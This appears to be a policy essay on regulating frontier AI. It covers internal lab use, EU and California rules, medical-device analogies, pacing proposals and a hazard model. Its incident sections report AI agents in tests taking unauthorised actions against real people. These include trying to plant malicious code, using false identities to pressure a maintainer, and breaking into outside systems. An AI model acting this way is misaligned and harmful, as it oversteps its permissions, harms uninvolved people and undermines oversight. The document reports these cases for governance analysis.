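This is a strong argument for restricting research whose results would be dangerous in themselves. It is weaker for research that becomes dangerous only after a developer builds and releases a product, since a regulator can still intervene at either stage.

Publishing a model's weights is both research and deployment, because outside scientists can study the model in detail and anyone else can run it. The developer cannot recall the copies, and the model's safeguards may not last. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on an attempt to make downloadable protein models safer by leaving dangerous material out of their training data. The institute found that the method worked but might not withstand further training by users.

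A developer also cannot limit how many people use published weights. In Gans's irreversible case with an 11% chance of harm, the best choice was to let 44% of the economy adopt AI. If the only options were full adoption and none, none would be better. A regulator could therefore reasonably approve a model for a limited online release while refusing to let its developer publish the weights.

### Use inside the lab

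Long before labs sell their models, they use them to write code, run experiments and help design the next model. A rule that takes effect at public release does not cover this internal deployment.

Suppose internal use of each new model adds half as much state hazard as a full release. In the earlier example, delaying each public release by six months would then reduce the total state hazard from 6% to 4.8% instead of 3.6%, so the delay would lose half its benefit. Internal use might add less than half, because a company has fewer employees than customers and can watch them more closely. It might also add more, because a model inside a lab may have access to valuable code, large amounts of computing power and its own successors.

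Internal use also weakens the claim that delaying deployment does little harm. A lab that cannot sell a model may still use it to speed up its research, so a rule meant to slow deployment could leave the public with older models while the lab moves further ahead.

### When tests cause incidents

Even a test before release can affect outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which several AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The testers had allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cybersecurity safeguards to find out what the models could do. In a minority of runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the person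 in charge. That person refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The conditions were unusual, and faulty instructions had made the challenge seem impossible in some runs. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, or when the model understood that its actions were real. Anthropic told Axios that the incident showed a need for broader discussion of how to evaluate such agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

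A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported three similar incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside company's test environment had mistakenly given the models internet access. Anthropic (2026) later described a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the records, and it found them only in August. Since a developer overlooked this incident for seven months, a regulator cannot assume that harmful use will be easy to observe.

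These incidents also expose a gap in the economic models. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm to outsiders grows with the number of users, so a small test can do little damage. Gans describes learning in a laboratory as if its only downside were the time it takes. But a single agent with internet access can reach people who never agreed to take part in a test.

Research therefore needs its own safety rules, which can differ from those for deployment. AISI responded by tightening control of internet access, monitoring tests as they run, and checking that agents can solve the tasks as intended. These measures restrict how researchers run a dangerous model but not which questions they can study.

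### What existing models can still add

The risks of internal use and testing may be a reason to reverse the original policy, so that people remain free to use existing models while governments slow the development of stronger ones. Users would have to wait for better models, but existing models can still bring large gains as more people use them and learn to use them well.

Suppose AI saves its users 20% of their working time and half of all workers use it. The overall saving is then 10% of working time. If three-quarters of workers used the same model, the saving would rise to 15%. If the number of users stayed the same but a new model cut the time their tasks take by a further 8%, the saving would rise only to 13.2%.

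Merali's experiment gives some support for this, because access to any model improved people's work, but a stronger model did not raise its quality further. More computing power can also help without a better model. In Gan's calculations, the monthly value of AI services rises with the square root of the computing power used to serve customers, so quadrupling that computing power doubles the value.

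But wider use of existing models does not help with jobs that none of them can do, and it adds state hazard. It could also speed up research despite the restrictions, because AI labs are among the heaviest users of their own models. A rule meant to slow development would have to cover this internal use as well as new training runs.

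## Where laws and pacing proposals draw the line

Most AI rules now in force apply when a model reaches the market and largely do not cover earlier research, so they must distinguish small updates from new products. The 2026 proposals for slowing frontier AI mostly target what labs do before a model reaches customers.

### Research and modified models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU laws still apply to the work it exempts.

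The strictest duties for models on the market apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything the original developer does to a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o, as SemiAnalysis reports, the two would apparently count as one model, despite the large gap in their capability. The developer's duties continue throughout the lifecycle, so they also apply to upgrades.

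A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. A modification that used 20% of the original compute would stay below the threshold, however much more capable it made the model.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. The law would therefore cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations if its developer used another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Under EU rules, an outside company that did the reinforcement learning would not become the provider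 of a new model, because it would have added only 22% to the original training compute.

The law requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must explain how they decide what counts as substantial. They must also summarize for the state, normally every three months, their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

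### When companies test again

Anthropic's policy used to require a full assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of further training had accumulated. At the twelvefold annual growth that Forethought cites, effective compute grows fourfold in a little under seven months, so the two triggers would have come at about the same time. If progress became twice as fast, the fourfold trigger would come after little more than three months. The version Anthropic adopted in February 2026 relies on risk reports every three to six months.

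OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every new frontier model it plans to release, as well as important agents it uses only internally. It also covers updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes that make an earlier assessment out of date, such as publishing a model's weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for another assessment when a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

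These triggers are somewhat circular, because a company cannot know that an update is unexpectedly capable until it tests the update. In practice, the company needs to run a quick test on every update and a thorough one on those that stand out.

### Medical devices

US regulators have much more experience with products that change in small steps. Under 510(k), the usual route for moderate-risk medical devices, a manufacturer can sell a new device if it shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A later change needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it greatly alters what the device is for. For smaller changes, the manufacturer records why it didn't need to file a new application.

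The comparison device may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older one. If each device could be 2% worse than its predecessor without anyone noticing, quality would fall by about a third after 20 generations. DePuy's ASR XL metal hip reached American patients this way without clinical trials, and the company recalled it in 2010 because too many had failed. A company that judges each AI model's marginal risk against the latest models faces the same problem.

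A newer route lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a device together with a plan for future changes to it. The plan lists the changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and how they could affect patients. For example, the maker of software that reads scans might get permission to retrain it on images from new hospitals as long as it still detects at least 95% of tumours. The maker could release a version that detects 96% without another application, but would need to apply again for one that detects 94%. Using the software for a different disease would also require a new application.

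These plans suit changes whose effects a manufacturer can list and measure in advance. They would work for a model that reads scans or translates documents, but not for a general-purpose model that might gain an ability nobody thought to test.

| Rule | When a change gets fresh scrutiny | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, original developer | Continuously, as part of the same model's life | The developer assesses the risks; the Commission must establish a breach |
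| AI Act, outside modifier | When the change uses over a third of the original compute | The modifier must work out whether it has crossed the line, and document its changes |
| SB 53 | When the developer's own criteria class the change as substantial | The developer publishes its assessment; the state must prove a violation |
| Company frameworks | When capability or conditions of use change significantly | Staff must satisfy the company's own decision-makers |
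| 510(k) | When the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer must show equivalence before selling |
| FDA plan agreed in advance | When the change falls outside the plan | The manufacturer must show in advance that its tests are adequate |

Only the device rules make a company persuade a regulator before it sells the product.

### Tests that reached the outside world

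The EU's exemption for testing faces its first serious dispute. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations. In October, the Commission asked both developers for information, a step that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first test of the rules.

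*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disputed the Act's scope. Both incidents happened during tests, and Article 2(8) exempts tests done before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

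The text of the Act partly supports each side. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess dangers that arise from development as well as from use, which would make little sense if development were wholly exempt. The exemption is also hard to apply if the model in the test was already on sale. The exception for real-world testing gives the Commission weaker support, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which may not cover an accidental escape. If it does not, the Act would regulate a developer that deliberately tested a system on the public but not one that lost control of a laboratory test.

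### Regulating use or regulating developers

Lawmakers can avoid deciding which tests and updates count by regulating only what people do with AI. A rule on medical advice can apply to any model that gives it, old or new. Researchers stay free to experiment, and existing laws against fraud or discrimination cover many harms, as ICLE argues. The rules can also be strict for hiring and lenient for writing poems, even when the same model does both.

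Rules about use work only if there is a user whom the law can hold responsible and deter. A terrorist will not obey them, and when a model escapes during a test, there may be no user. Such rules also do little about a lab that secretly builds a dangerous model and uses it to design the next one.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025, for the Carnegie Endowment, that the law should instead regulate the largest developers as entities. The rules would apply to a company based on something like its annual spending on AI research. Its duties could cover security, training and internal use, without anyone having to decide whether each update was a new model. This approach also avoids relying on training compute, an increasingly poor guide to capability.

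The main weakness of entity rules, which apply to companies based on their size, is that size may stop being a good guide to danger. If hardware and algorithms improve as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.7 million in three years. An entity rule would miss a small developer that repeated that run, while burdening a large developer's harmless products. Lawmakers can combine entity rules with rules on use, applying rules on use to everyday harms and entity rules to dangers that arise inside the biggest labs.

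### Four ways to pace the frontier

Proposals to "pace" AI, meaning to delay the arrival of more capable systems, mostly follow the entity approach. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. The following week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out four options for US regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. They work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and expects it to be very dangerous.

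| Option | Example | What an auditor would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | That nobody is training better models |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the lab uses its compute |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models the researchers use |
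| Limit on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

They would start with the simplest option and move towards the last, using only one of the middle two. All four options restrict the work that leads to stronger models, but not the use of existing ones.

In the second option, auditors would check that the lab published its code and results, so they would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. Having to publish would also discourage the lab from using that compute to get ahead of rivals. If 70% of compute went to customers and 25% to published work, only 5% would be left for secret improvements.

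Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best option if regulators can implement it well, since it would reward a company for choosing safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient. But the limit depends on subjective judgments. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the same group's blog, Westover (2026) argues against relying on a similar scheme, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so commercial pressure would probably determine the outcome when a decision is close. Such a scheme might also slow a lab too late, and it would not prevent theft of the lab's research.

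By November, the group had a more specific plan. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose having auditors verify how each company uses its compute, then capping the share used to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion" driven by AI that improves itself.

### Amodei's waiting period

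In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. He wanted labs to host independent evaluators, democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

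*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because AI's benefits are large.

His speed limit is an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. It restricts only this use, which could make progress self-reinforcing, and does not stop customers from using the model in the meantime.

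*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the proposed waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate generously assumes that every incremental improvement has to wait. If the rule covered only "significantly" better models, a lab could avoid some of the delay by releasing many small upgrades. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day period. Lifland thinks this would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in place throughout.

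Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an agreement.

### Loss as a speed limit

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to keep building smarter AI but also to limit how far it exceeds people. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes their two principles: the limits should evolve, and developers should have to prove that safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Downes, a writer on education technology, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

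They pointed to perplexity as a measure. Jakub Pachocki had proposed it when he published OpenAI's loss record. Labs would agree not to go below a certain loss until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. Loss is useful because labs can calculate it for any pretrained model, and test scores near a ceiling do not affect it.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures in December but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details:

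- **It misses much of a model's capability.** GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's internal index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- **It is easy to game.** A developer could change how it trains a model so that its loss looked worse, at almost no cost to its ability.
- **It would push labs towards reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this kind of training carries a greater risk that models will behave in ways people do not intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

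Kaplan would also track models' capability after all training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a lab could game a perplexity limit. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Labs could also keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, then catch up quickly if someone lifted or broke it. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as a first standard that others could improve, and note that Pachocki had acknowledged that it would miss gains made after pretraining.

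Ivanov calculates from open-weight models that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if his results carry over to the leading labs. Halving the rate on Epoch's index would mean about 7 points a year instead of 14, still slightly faster than before reasoning models appeared. The remaining progress would come from the kind of training that worries Kaplan.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

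These proposals try to limit danger without delaying AI so long that a rival takes the lead. Gan asks when a regulator can guarantee both. The regulator would have to keep the monthly hazard of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, below a set ceiling. It would also have to ensure that no level of capability arrives more than a year later than it would if development ran at full speed.

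In the model, a lab divides its compute among customers, research to improve capabilities, and safety research. The monthly hazard is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the lab's best model, and speed is how fast F is rising. State hazard, h, is the danger of having a model, and step hazard, k, is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of all later ones.

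The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. This takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline extends it to 30 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling even if development then stopped, so the lab has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. In the main scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all compute goes to safety research, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months.

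If safety research is less productive, that minimum rises in proportion:

| Productivity of safety research (main scenario = 1) | Minimum time to learn enough | Can a lab keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 months | Not ruled out |
| 1 | 17.2 months | Not ruled out |
| 0.5 | 34 months | No |
| 0.25 | 69 months | No |

If the productivity of safety research is below about 0.57, no plan lets a regulator both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline. Nobody has measured whether it is above or below that value.

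The table gives only necessary conditions, because a lab must also use some compute to advance capability. Gan therefore works out a plan that would succeed if productivity were at least 0.69. The lab does only safety research for the first 12 months. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

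At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development in the main scenario. Customers get no AI services for 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the services' value over five years because the lab has far more compute to serve them later. If the regulator knew that productivity was 1, the lab could learn for just 7.5 months, and customers would lose 4.1%.

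The plan's total chance of catastrophe is low because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. The ceiling allows a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, and if the hazard stayed there for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 77%.

The plan also relies on early safety research continuing to protect much stronger AI models. If half of that research became useless as capability rose, the plan would need a productivity above 1. The model also assumes the lab obeys the rules, and it represents the rival only through the deadline.

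Gan stresses that the numbers are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% risk, the year of permitted delay and the number of companies all come from one worked example by the AI Futures Project. The productivity of safety research also comes from that example; Gan inferred it from the group's judgment that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. If the risk were lower and the ceiling fell in proportion, the required productivity would stay the same. But if the ceiling stayed the same and the full-speed risk were 5%, the lower of the medians in the survey that Jones cites, the minimum time for safety research would fall from 17.2 months to about three months, and the two promises would hardly conflict.
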